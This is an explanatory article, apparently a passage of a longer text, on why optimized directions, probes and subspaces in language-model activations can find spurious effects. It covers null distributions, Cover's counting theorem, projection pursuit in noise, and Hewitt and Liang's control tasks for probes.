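# Optimized directions and subspaces that find any effect they are searched for

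## What does it mean to search for a direction, and why can success mislead?

A neural network, such as a language model, turns its input into an output through a series of calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. One of their most common methods is to pick a concept, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful, and look for a direction in the space of these numbers that is associated with it. Sometimes they compute the direction with a simple formula. Often they use an optimizer, a program that adjusts numbers step by step to improve a score, and keep the direction that best predicts the concept or makes the network behave as they want. But an optimizer with thousands of numbers to adjust can reach a high score even when the network has no mechanism of the kind the researchers had in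 mind. A mechanism here means a computation that the network performs on ordinary inputs, without intervention.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one token position for a given input.

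*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the parts of a layer. The residual stream is a running total at each token position. Every layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back. Apart from some rescaling, the total at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head compares the current token with the others it has access to, gives each a weight, and brings over a weighted sum of information from their positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. After the last layer,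 another matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability of coming next.

Barez and colleagues explain why individual entries of an activation mostly don't stand for single concepts. A single neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated, and in the residual stream the architecture doesn't single out individual axes. Researchers therefore look for directions that may combine all the axes. The assumption that concepts correspond to such directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and their survey treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings and not in others.

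In a toy activation space with three dimensions, a network might compute h = (2, 1, 3) for some input. A direction is a vector of length 1, such as v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation's value along v is their dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2, which a researcher who believes that v stands for politeness would interpret as a politeness of 2. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of k independent directions, and k is its rank. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give a subspace of rank 2. The component of h in that subspace is (2, 1, 0), and the remainder, (0, 0, 3), is perpendicular to it.

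Intuitions from three dimensions are unreliable in three thousand, though. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of the bell curve. In one dimension most of its mass lies near the centre, but in many dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell far from the centre. The main language model in Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, has about 7 billion parameters and a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the shell of a standard bell curve has a radius of about 60 and a thickness of only two or three. More importantly for a search, an optimizer turning a direction in this model has 3,583 angles to adjust, compared with two in the three-dimensional toy space.

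### Reading, writing, and where the vector comes from

Reading means letting the network run as usual and predicting something from its activations. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label while the network stays fixed. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label computes v·h + b, where b is a learned constant, and predicts yes if the result is positive.

Writing means changing something inside the run and observing the output. With a steering vector v, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A soft prompt consists of one or more extra input vectors, which need not correspond to any word. These vectors are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every number in them to lower a penalty called the loss. Patching inserts an activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange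 and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores an activation, and inserts it at the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers Paris instead of Rome, the inserted activation matters for the answer.

Subspace patching replaces only the component in a chosen subspace. For a single direction, patching from input A into input B gives

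h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v.

In the toy space, let B be the old activation (2, 1, 3), with value 2 along v, and let A be (5, 0, 1), with value 3 along v. The patch adds 1 × v to B, giving (2.6, 1.8, 3). This activation has A's value along v and matches B in every direction perpendicular to v.

There are several ways to find v. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) compares the first three constructions below. Soft prompts and distributed alignment search (DAS) fit the same scheme. DAS uses gradient descent to find a subspace where patching produces the desired output. M is the frozen network, x an input, y a label and a the desired answer.

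| Construction | Where the numbers come from | What the optimizer improves |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | average h where y = 1, minus average h where y = 0 | nothing; it is a fixed formula |
| Probe | the v and b with the lowest total loss(y, v·h + b) | the prediction of the label |
| Optimized steering vector | the v with the lowest total loss(M(h + v), a) | the network's output |
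| Soft prompt | the input vectors p with the lowest total loss(M(p, x), a) | the network's output |
| DAS | the subspace with the lowest total loss(M(patched h), a) | the network's output under the patch |

A difference of class means is computed without optimizing for any effect on the output, so if adding it to the activations changes the output, that is a finding. An optimized steering vector is selected because it changes the output on the training examples, so reporting that it changes the output largely shows that the optimizer works. *Steering Geometry* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "distribution-driven" and "behavior-centric" steering methods. Barez and colleagues count flexibility as the advantage of the optimized methods and heavier computation as their disadvantage, but the same flexibility also makes their successes harder to interpret.

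It isn't always clear whether a direction was optimized for an effect. A probe's weight vector is optimized to improve predictions, so if adding it to the activations changes the output, that effect was not what the vector was optimized for. Using a fixed formula can also involve a search. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a well-known "refusal direction" as a difference of means between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, but according to Barez and colleagues, Arditi's team chose it by comparing many layers and token positions. Picking the best of a few hundred vectors computed by a formula is also optimization, though a weak kind.

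### Three ways to succeed without the mechanism

An optimizer can fit chance patterns in the sample. In any finite set of examples, the true sentences may happen to be slightly longer than the false ones, or to have higher values along some direction. With thousands of dimensions to choose from, a search will often find a direction along which such patterns line up with the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish seemed to respond to photographs of people. It argues that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the chance of choosing a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the candidates.

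Held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the search, expose a direction that fits only the accidents of one sample. Those accidents do not recur in new examples, so the score drops towards chance. This test requires the held-out examples to be separate from those used in the search. Nwadike and colleagues trained a network on number puzzles in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. Puzzles with the same target can have almost identical solutions, so they put all puzzles with a given target on the same side of the split. Using the held-out scores to choose a layer also undermines the test, because it makes those examples part of the search. Even properly separated examples share the stable regularities of their source. In an example from Barez and colleagues, word frequency is correlated with part of speech, so a probe for nouns may be detecting frequency instead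 and will keep doing so on new text.

Testing on held-out data does not help detect a vector that produces the answer by itself. Because layers add to the residual stream, an inserted vector can pass through to the end more or less intact. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) expresses this as C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d), where d is the added vector and C is the final step that turns the residual stream into scores for tokens. If C(d) gives "Paris" a high score, adding d makes "Paris" more likely after a sentence about football as well as after one about France. A researcher looking for where the network stores its knowledge of French geography has instead built a vector that directly raises the score of "Paris". The vector will pass a test on ten thousand new prompts because its effect hardly depends on the prompt.

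Shih and colleagues describe a way to tell whether an edit supplied a state or an answer, for tasks whose rules the researcher knows. The researcher edits the value that the network is supposed to be tracking, then varies the operation that comes next. The output changes with the operation if the edit supplied a state, because the network computes onward from the edited value, but stays the same if the edit supplied an answer.

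The remaining possibility is that the search activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if its value hardly differs between the inputs being compared, but pushing the activation along it would change the output. The network cannot be using such a direction to tell those inputs apart, yet an intervention along it can change the output just as if the patch had overwritten the concept. Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal this problem either, because the pathway is part of the network's weights and is therefore available on every new input.

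An unusually large intervention is a warning sign that it has left the ordinary range. Shih and colleagues measured two effective steering vectors, one in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model, and compared them with the change in activation between a prompt that demonstrates the task properly and a scrambled version of it. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. When shrunk to natural length, they had almost no effect. These vectors were computed from averages, not by gradient descent, so the problem is not limited to optimization, although optimizing without a limit on length can easily cause it. The comparison covers only one task and one layer per model, and it does not show which pathway the long vectors activated.

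### Three claims behind one sentence

"We found a direction for X" can mean any of the following:

- Information about X is present in the activations.
- One can control the output with respect to X from here.
- The network uses this direction when it deals with X.

A probe that does well on held-out data supports the claim of presence and, by itself, nothing more. Later layers may never touch the information; Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one way in which it can sit there unused. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the slide from "decodable" to "computed by the network" among the field's standing errors, as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. (A failed probe does not show absence either, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for that probe.)

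Probes can predict a property from a network's activations even when no tested direction reliably controls it. In the 3-million-parameter puzzle-solving network of Nwadike and colleagues, probes predicted fairly well whether the final answer would be right. Near the end of a solution, they scored a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 94% of the time. But none of the directions the researchers built, including those optimized directly for correct answers, reliably made the network solve more puzzles.

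Controlling a model's behaviour with a vector does not show that the model normally uses that vector's direction. The vector may supply the answer itself or activate a pathway that is otherwise idle. Control also does not show that the behaviour is located where the intervention was made. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the results of tracing, a method for locating where a model recalls a fact, were unrelated to how well edits at those places worked.

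Use does not guarantee control either. A network may use a direction and still show no change when someone alters it, if other components carry the same information or act as a backup. Even when all three claims hold, the direction need not be the only one. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. A direction that successfully steers refusal may capture one of several internal representations of it, so calling it "the refusal direction" makes a further claim that needs its own evidence.

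To judge any of these claims, we need to know what the search would have produced if the claim were false. Leavitt and Morcos complain that interpretability hypotheses too often lack a concrete null outcome of this kind. A null distribution is the collection of results that the same procedure, including the optimizer, gives when the claimed relation is absent by construction, for instance after a researcher has shuffled the labels. A probe's 80% accuracy is some evidence for the claimed relation if searches on shuffled labels rarely pass 55%, but very little evidence if they often reach 78%.

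## How easily does a search find structure in pure noise?

The simplest null distribution comes from data with no structure. Suppose we have n = 1,000 points in d = 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a language model with about 7 billion parameters. We draw every coordinate independently from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), then label a random 500 of the points "true" and the other 500 "false". The gap along a direction v is the distance between the two class means along v, measured in standard deviations. The labels are unrelated to the points, so the true gap is zero in every direction. A search through the sample will still find gaps, and their size depends mostly on how the search works.

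### A thousand points with meaningless labels

Suppose first that a researcher fixes v before seeing the data. Each point's value along v is a weighted sum of independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the squared weights add up to 1, so the value is also standard Gaussian. The average of 500 such values has variance 1/500. The gap is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is 1/500 + 1/500 = 4/n and its standard deviation is 2/√n, or about 0.06.

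Suppose the researcher now tries many random directions and keeps the best. Let D be the vector from the mean of the "false" points to the mean of the "true" points, so that the gap along any direction v is the dot product v·D. Each of D's 4,096 coordinates has variance 4/n, so its squared length is close to 4d/n and its length is close to 2√(d/n) = 4.05. The dot product of a random direction with the unit vector along D is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d = 1/64. Multiplying by 4.05 gives the standard deviation of the gap, which is again 0.06. A Gaussian value falls more than four standard deviations from the mean about once in 16,000 draws, so the best of 10,000 random directions lies about four standard deviations out and gives a gap of about 0.25. For N directions, the best gap grows slowly, roughly like √(2 ln N) times 0.06. Doubling it from 0.25 to 0.5 would take something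 like 10¹⁶ directions.

The product v·D is largest when v points along D, and the gap is then the full length of D, about 4.0 standard deviations. This is the difference-of-means direction, so the fixed formula gives the same direction that an optimizer would reach if its only goal were to maximize the gap.

Averaging noise separates the two classes this cleanly because every point contributes to D. A "true" point x enters D as (2/n)x, and the dot product of x with itself is about 4,096, so x's own contribution adds about 8.2 to x·D. Dividing by the length of D leaves a shift of about +2.0 along v. Each "false" point gets a shift of −2.0 in the same way. The other 999 points add Gaussian noise with standard deviation close to 1. The two classes therefore form bell curves centred at +2 and −2, and a threshold at zero puts 98% of the points on the correct side.

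| How the researcher gets v | Gap on the data searched | Points on the correct side | Gap on 1,000 fresh points |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixes it in advance | 2/√n ≈ 0.06 | 51% | 0 ± 0.06 |
| keeps the best of 10,000 random directions | ≈ 0.25 | 55% | 0 ± 0.06 |
| takes the difference of class means | 2√(d/n) ≈ 4.0 | 98% | 0 ± 0.06 |

Fresh points contributed nothing to D, so for them v is a direction fixed in advance. The calculation for a fixed direction then applies, and the gap falls to about zero.

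The table shows why random directions are too weak a baseline for an optimized one. In pure noise, a researcher could find a direction with a gap of 4.0 while none of 10,000 random directions got past 0.25. Adding more random directions wouldn't help, because a random direction would need a cosine of at least 0.5 with D to get even half of the optimized gap, and the chance of that is below e^(−d/8), or about 1 in 10²²². Optimizing the direction multiplies the typical gap by √d = 64, while 10,000 random tries multiply it by about 4. Comparing the two therefore measures how good the search is rather than whether the data contain a real effect. The fair comparison repeats the same search with shuffled labels, which in this example would give a gap of about 4.05, with a standard deviation of 0.045.

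A real signal barely changes the gap on the searched data. Suppose the two classes truly differ by one standard deviation along some direction. The real difference and the noise in D are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the gap rises from 4.05 to √(1 + 16.4) = 4.17. On fresh data, the gap along the same v is about 1/4.17 = 0.24, because v is mostly noise and only partly aligned with the true direction. This 0.24 is much stronger evidence than the 0.25 from the best of 10,000 random directions, because the researcher chose v before seeing the fresh points, so 0.24 is nearly four standard errors above zero. It is also only about a quarter of the true separation, so a weak held-out result can come from a strong signal whose direction the search estimated poorly.

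More examples shrink the false gap, but slowly. To bring 2√(d/n) down to 0.2, the researcher needs 100 examples per dimension, or about 410,000 labelled activations.

### How many labellings can a hyperplane separate?

The difference of means still misclassifies about 2% of the points. A probe trained to reduce its errors can do better, and in the Gaussian example it can always classify every point correctly. The classical result is a counting theorem best known from Cover (1965), *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. A report from the previous year, Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, already contains the proof. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to work by Steiner in 1826.

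The theorem concerns n points in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. Gaussian points satisfy this with probability one. There are 2ⁿ ways to give the points two labels. The number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin separates without error is

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ].

The count doesn't depend on where the points are, as long as they are in general position. Cover proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If all the hyperplanes that produce a given labelling of the first n points leave the new point on the same side, only one label for it works. If they leave it on different sides, one of them passes exactly through it, and both labels work. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so both labels work for C(n, d−1) of the old labellings. Therefore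 C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. If n is at most d, there are too few tosses to reach d heads, so the share is 100%. If n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and by symmetry the chance of fewer than d heads is exactly one half. In high dimensions, the share drops abruptly around n = 2d. With d = 4,096, a hyperplane can separate about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400.

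A probe's constant term b counts as one extra dimension, because it lets the hyperplane move away from the origin. For four points in a plane with no three on a line, the formula with d = 3 gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

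So for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings of the 1,000 Gaussian points, some probe classifies every point correctly. A probe's perfect score on the training data therefore carries no information about the labels, so researchers train probes on arbitrary labels as a control. Such a probe is also easy to find. Cover notes that a standard training procedure finds a separating surface in a finite number of steps whenever one exists.

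Cover also studied new points, calling one ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training data put it in different classes. When n is at most d, every new point in general position is ambiguous. With three training points per dimension, about half of new points are still ambiguous, averaged over the separable labellings. He warns that people commonly expect a large training set to settle how new points will be classified, and that this intuition is misleading for random labels. His calculation deliberately leaves out any tendency of real categories to form clusters. When a real probe trained on fewer examples than dimensions succeeds on held-out data, its success must come from structure of that kind, together with the training method's preference for some hyperplanes over others, because the separability of the training set can't account for it.

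The same freedom extends beyond two classes. Cover shows in a paper on orderings that when d is at least n − 1, for any ordering of n points there is a direction that puts them in that order. A researcher could rank 1,000 prompts by an invented "sincerity score" and find a direction along which their activations have exactly that ranking. A direction can even give each point a prescribed value, because it consists of 4,096 numbers and prescribing the values of 1,000 points imposes only 1,000 linear equations on them. In the Gaussian example, some direction puts every "true" point at about +1.76 and every "false" point at about −1.76 (±√((d−n)/n)), with no spread within either class.

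### Finding shapes without labels

A search can find false structure even without labels. Huber (1985), in *Projection Pursuit*, describes a family of methods, called projection pursuit, in which a computer looks for "interesting" low-dimensional views of a dataset. In practice, "interesting" usually means far from a bell curve. Two clumps along a direction suggest two kinds of input, and a long tail suggests a feature that is rarely active.

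One reason to treat a bell curve as uninteresting is a theorem from Diaconis and Freedman's 1984 paper *Asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*. As Meckes (2008) restates it in *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, if the vectors in a large, high-dimensional collection have nearly equal lengths and are mostly nearly perpendicular to one another, their values along most directions look Gaussian, whatever structure the data have. Her example is the set of corners of a high-dimensional cube. Along any edge of the cube, half of the corners sit at 0 and half at 1, which looks nothing like a bell curve. But a random direction mixes thousands of coordinates, and their sum looks Gaussian for the same reason that the total of many dice does.

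Random directions are therefore a poor baseline in a second way. They find almost nothing in noise, and they also find almost nothing in the cube, where there is plenty to find. Meckes puts a lower bound on the expected number of random directions that one must try before one of them looks noticeably non-Gaussian, and the bound grows exponentially with the dimension. (She makes no claim that her bounds are sharp, and the constants in them are tiny.)

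"Most directions" leaves room for exceptions, and an optimizer looks for exceptions. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied pure Gaussian noise and asked which shapes some direction in it can show. The answer depends on the ratio d/n as both numbers grow:

- If d/n goes to zero, every direction looks Gaussian.
- If d/n settles at a positive constant, some non-Gaussian shapes are available, and which ones depends on the constant.
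- If d/n goes to infinity, some direction approximates any distribution whatsoever.

"Projection pursuit in high dimensions" concludes that when there are few examples and many variables, projection pursuit may detect apparent structure "that has no statistical significance", regardless of how it measures interestingness. But if each direction combines only a few of the variables, the projected data all look Gaussian in the limit, at least when the ratio of variables to examples approaches a positive constant. A search over combinations of a few neurons therefore has much less room to find false structure than a search over dense directions.

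Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, report a result by Pires and Branco about a sample of n points in at least n − 1 dimensions. For any arrangement of n dots, some two-dimensional projection of the data matches it, up to shifting, stretching and shearing. A scatter plot of 1,000 activations with at least 999 dimensions could therefore show three clusters, a ring or the outline of a fish. As Radojicic and colleagues point out, this doesn't contradict Diaconis and Freedman, whose claim was about most projections, in the limit.

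Even so, the structure that a search can find in noise is limited. In the running example, the standard deviation of the sample along its most spread-out direction is about 1 + √(d/n) = 3.0, so no direction has a standard deviation of 5. But a researcher who looks for the axis of greatest variance will still find one with about three times the true standard deviation, even though the underlying distribution varies equally in all directions.

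*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) gives a bound that covers shapes in general. The discrepancy along a direction is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of sample points below the threshold and the true share. For a direction chosen without looking at the sample, the expected discrepancy is at most a constant times √(1/n). For the worst direction, the bound is a constant times √(d/n). Apart from constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of √d, the same factor of 64 that separated the difference of means from a fixed direction.

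### Which false shapes can an algorithm reach?

A search may fail to find a strange-looking direction even when one exists. Finding a direction that separates labels is easy whenever there is one, but finding a direction along which the data match a chosen shape is not a convex problem, so an optimizer can get stuck. *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines exactly which shapes a large class of algorithms can find in Gaussian noise when n and d grow in proportion. These are algorithms whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in the data, where the constant doesn't grow with the dimension. They include many common gradient-based methods.

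The theorem describes the search using a particle that moves at random from time 0 to time 1. If the step size stays at 1, the particle's final position has a standard Gaussian distribution, like the values of the points along an unsearched direction. The algorithm's freedom to choose a direction corresponds to changing the step size along the way. In the simplest version of the theorem, which ignores the signs of the values, the mean squared difference between the step size and 1 can't exceed d/n at any moment. With 100 points per dimension, the difference is at most about 0.1 on average, and every distribution the search can reach is close to a bell curve. With d/n = 4.1, as in the running example, the limit is high enough for the step size to be zero, so the particle can stay still. This is consistent with the fact that when there are more dimensions than points, some directions give every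 point the value zero.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a direction suggests real structure if the shape of the data along it lies outside the set that algorithms can reach in noise. This is a better standard than "looks non-Gaussian", but for now it applies to independent standard Gaussian data, which activations are not. It also covers only the shapes these algorithms can find. Which shapes exist at all is still an open problem, although *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) gives outer bounds on them.

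Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, studied a model in which a real signal occupies a small subspace and all the remaining dimensions contain independent Gaussian noise. The search minimizes excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the standardized values, minus 3. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and reaches its minimum, −2, when half of the points have one value and half have another. A low value therefore suggests two clusters.

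They prove that with n − 1 or more noise dimensions, and n even, some direction made purely of noise reaches exactly −2. In the solution with points at +1.76 and −1.76, for example, all standardized values are +1 or −1, which gives a score of 1 − 3 = −2. No direction inside the signal subspace reaches that score if the subspace has at most n − 2 dimensions. The search therefore favors a fake pair of clusters over the real one. Adding noise dimensions removes no information about the real clusters, but it makes the search worse at finding them.

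Splitting the sample reveals that the winning direction is false, but it doesn't help find the true one. Searching fewer dimensions does. If the researcher knows the signal subspace and searches only there, the noise dimensions drop out, and nothing is lost as long as the true direction has negative excess kurtosis. The restriction has to come from outside the data, since choosing a subspace on the same sample is part of the search. Grozavescu and Girolami also measured how strong the signal had to be for the search to recover its direction. As the searched subspace grew from 2 to 32 dimensions, the required strength rose about 2.5-fold, or roughly as the 0.325th power of the number of dimensions. Their leading theoretical estimate, an exponent of 1/8, implies only a 1.4-fold rise. The measurements don't settle whether the growth follows a power law.

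### What changes when activations are correlated

In real activations the coordinates are correlated, and some directions carry far more variance than others. The Gaussian figures need a correction for this. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal axes, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Repeating the calculation for the difference of means gives a noise vector D with squared length of about 4(Σλ)/n. The variance of the points along D is about Σλ²/Σλ. Dividing the length of D by the square root of this variance gives a false gap of

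2√(d_eff / n), with d_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The effective dimension d_eff equals d when all the variances are equal, and is smaller otherwise. If the variance is spread evenly over only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, d_eff is 100 and the false gap from 1,000 points is 0.63 instead of 4.0. A fixed direction still gives about 0.06, and the best of 10,000 random directions roughly 0.24. Random directions therefore underestimate the false gap by a factor of less than 3, compared with 16 in the original example.

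Very uneven variances also change how random directions behave. Dümbgen and Zerial show, for data built by scaling and rotating independent components, that the Diaconis–Freedman effect requires that no single component keep a fixed share of the total variance as the dimension grows. If one component accounts for half of the variance, the shape of its distribution appears along nearly every random direction. If that component also takes one value for each class, a typical random direction separates the classes by about 1.3 standard deviations, so the dominant component raises the baseline for random directions in general. The effective dimension in this example is only about 4, but removing the dominant component raises it to about 4,095 if the remaining variance is evenly spread. *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors* (Meckes, 2009) quantifies the effect of uneven variance for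 projections onto several dimensions, with bounds that weaken as the largest variance along any one direction grows.

A low effective dimension protects against false structure better in some searches than in others. Cover's theorem requires only general position, so a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 is as useful for separating labels as one with a standard deviation of 1. If the other 3,996 dimensions in the example with 100 large dimensions are each given a standard deviation of 0.01, the effective dimension rises only from 100 to 101, and the false gap along the difference of means stays at 0.63. An unrestricted probe can still separate all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings. Doing so through the small dimensions requires weights about 100 times as large as in the original example, so a penalty on large weights prevents most of these separations. Rescaling every direction to equal variance before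 training removes this restriction.

Correlation between examples makes the false gap larger. Activations from neighbouring tokens in the same document can be nearly identical, and they often share a label. If 1,000 activations are really 50 groups of 20 near-copies, the n in the formula is 50. With an effective dimension of 100, the false gap is then 2√(100/50) = 2.8 instead of 0.63. Much of that gap also appears in held-out data if the split is random, because near-copies end up on both sides.

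## What does a probe's accuracy show if it can also learn arbitrary labels?

Held-out text repeats words from the training text, so a probe that has memorized an arbitrary fact about a word in training can use it again on the test text. A high held-out score may therefore reflect memorization by the probe, even if the network has computed nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing.

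### Random labels that carry over to new text

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers instead of a transformer. They built the control task as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with about the same frequencies as in the real data.
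2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", then every "run" in the training and test text counts as an adjective.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these tags and measure its accuracy on held-out text.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo's training did not involve the random tags, so the probe has to identify the word from each activation and store that word's tag in its own weights. The stored tags still apply to the same words in new sentences. The highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If the researcher instead drew a new tag for every occurrence, held-out accuracy would fall to chance, as it did for the Gaussian points, and the control would not detect this kind of memorization.

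| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 on the random ones. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the MLP has more than a million. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones, so the real task needed very little of the extra capacity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not consistently help.

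In a second task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent. The control arbitrarily assigned each word one of three rules: attach every occurrence to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. The large MLP was slightly more accurate on these rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

A probe can memorize real tags too, so selectivity does not measure the share of the accuracy that is due to the network. Knowing a word is usually enough to guess its part of speech. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context, and still got 93.7% on the real tags.

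Accuracy on random tags also complicates an older baseline, a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained recurrent network and probed the result. The large MLP scored about the same on real tags there (97.1%) as on ELMo's trained second layer (97.0%), but its accuracy on random tags was 95.5% on the untrained network and 88.2% on the trained layer. Without the random-tag scores, the trained layer would seem to encode nothing about parts of speech. Words are easier to identify in the untrained network's activations, which may be how the probe does so well there. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the trained layer must rely on something the network has learned. The linear probe supports this more strongly, because it gets only about 65% of random tags right on the trained layer, whereas an MLP that gets 88% right can still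 identify most words.

### Is memorizing a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between extracting a property and learning it. For them, probing means estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one, however large it is.

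They also object that the control task gives each word only one tag. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and context is needed to tell which. The control task removes this ambiguity, so the best possible solution is a lookup table that returns the stored tag for a known word and the most frequent tag for an unknown one. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorize badly, and they see no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of how people learn words.

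Their alternative keeps the real labels and changes the representation. A control function c takes an activation and returns something that contains less information, such as a fixed vector for the word without its context. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

which is the information that the activation adds to what the control already provides. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it for a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer, with fastText word vectors as the control. For English part-of-speech tags, the remaining uncertainty was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits out of 3.61. The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because processing an activation never adds information. The negative values arise because the two trained probes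 fall short of the ideal by different amounts, and these errors are about as large as many of the gains.

The information-theoretic view also partly undermines itself. If no two words in context ever produce the same activation, one can in principle recover the sentence from its activations, which then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest studying how easy the information is to extract, though they don't offer a measure. But ease of extraction only makes sense relative to some limit on effort, and a control task shows how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels within that limit. Their objections therefore count more against using selectivity to choose a probe than against reporting a control score next to the real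 one.

Control tasks also rest on the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by training three kinds of probe on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and on a copy with random weights. One kind, prompting, trains vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label.

| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
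|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe. For prompting, it falls from 74.5% to 7.7% when GPT-2's weights are randomized. The two baselines, random tags and random weights, also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which suggests that it is the method most prone to learning the task by itself. But with random weights it barely beats always guessing the most frequent tag, which suggests the opposite.

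In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same probe scored differently on random tags depending on the layer, and their paper treats accuracy as depending on both the probe and the representation. Selectivity is thus a fair way to compare probes on the same activations. But it may differ between two layers or two networks only because words are easier to identify in one of them.

### Charging a probe for its effort

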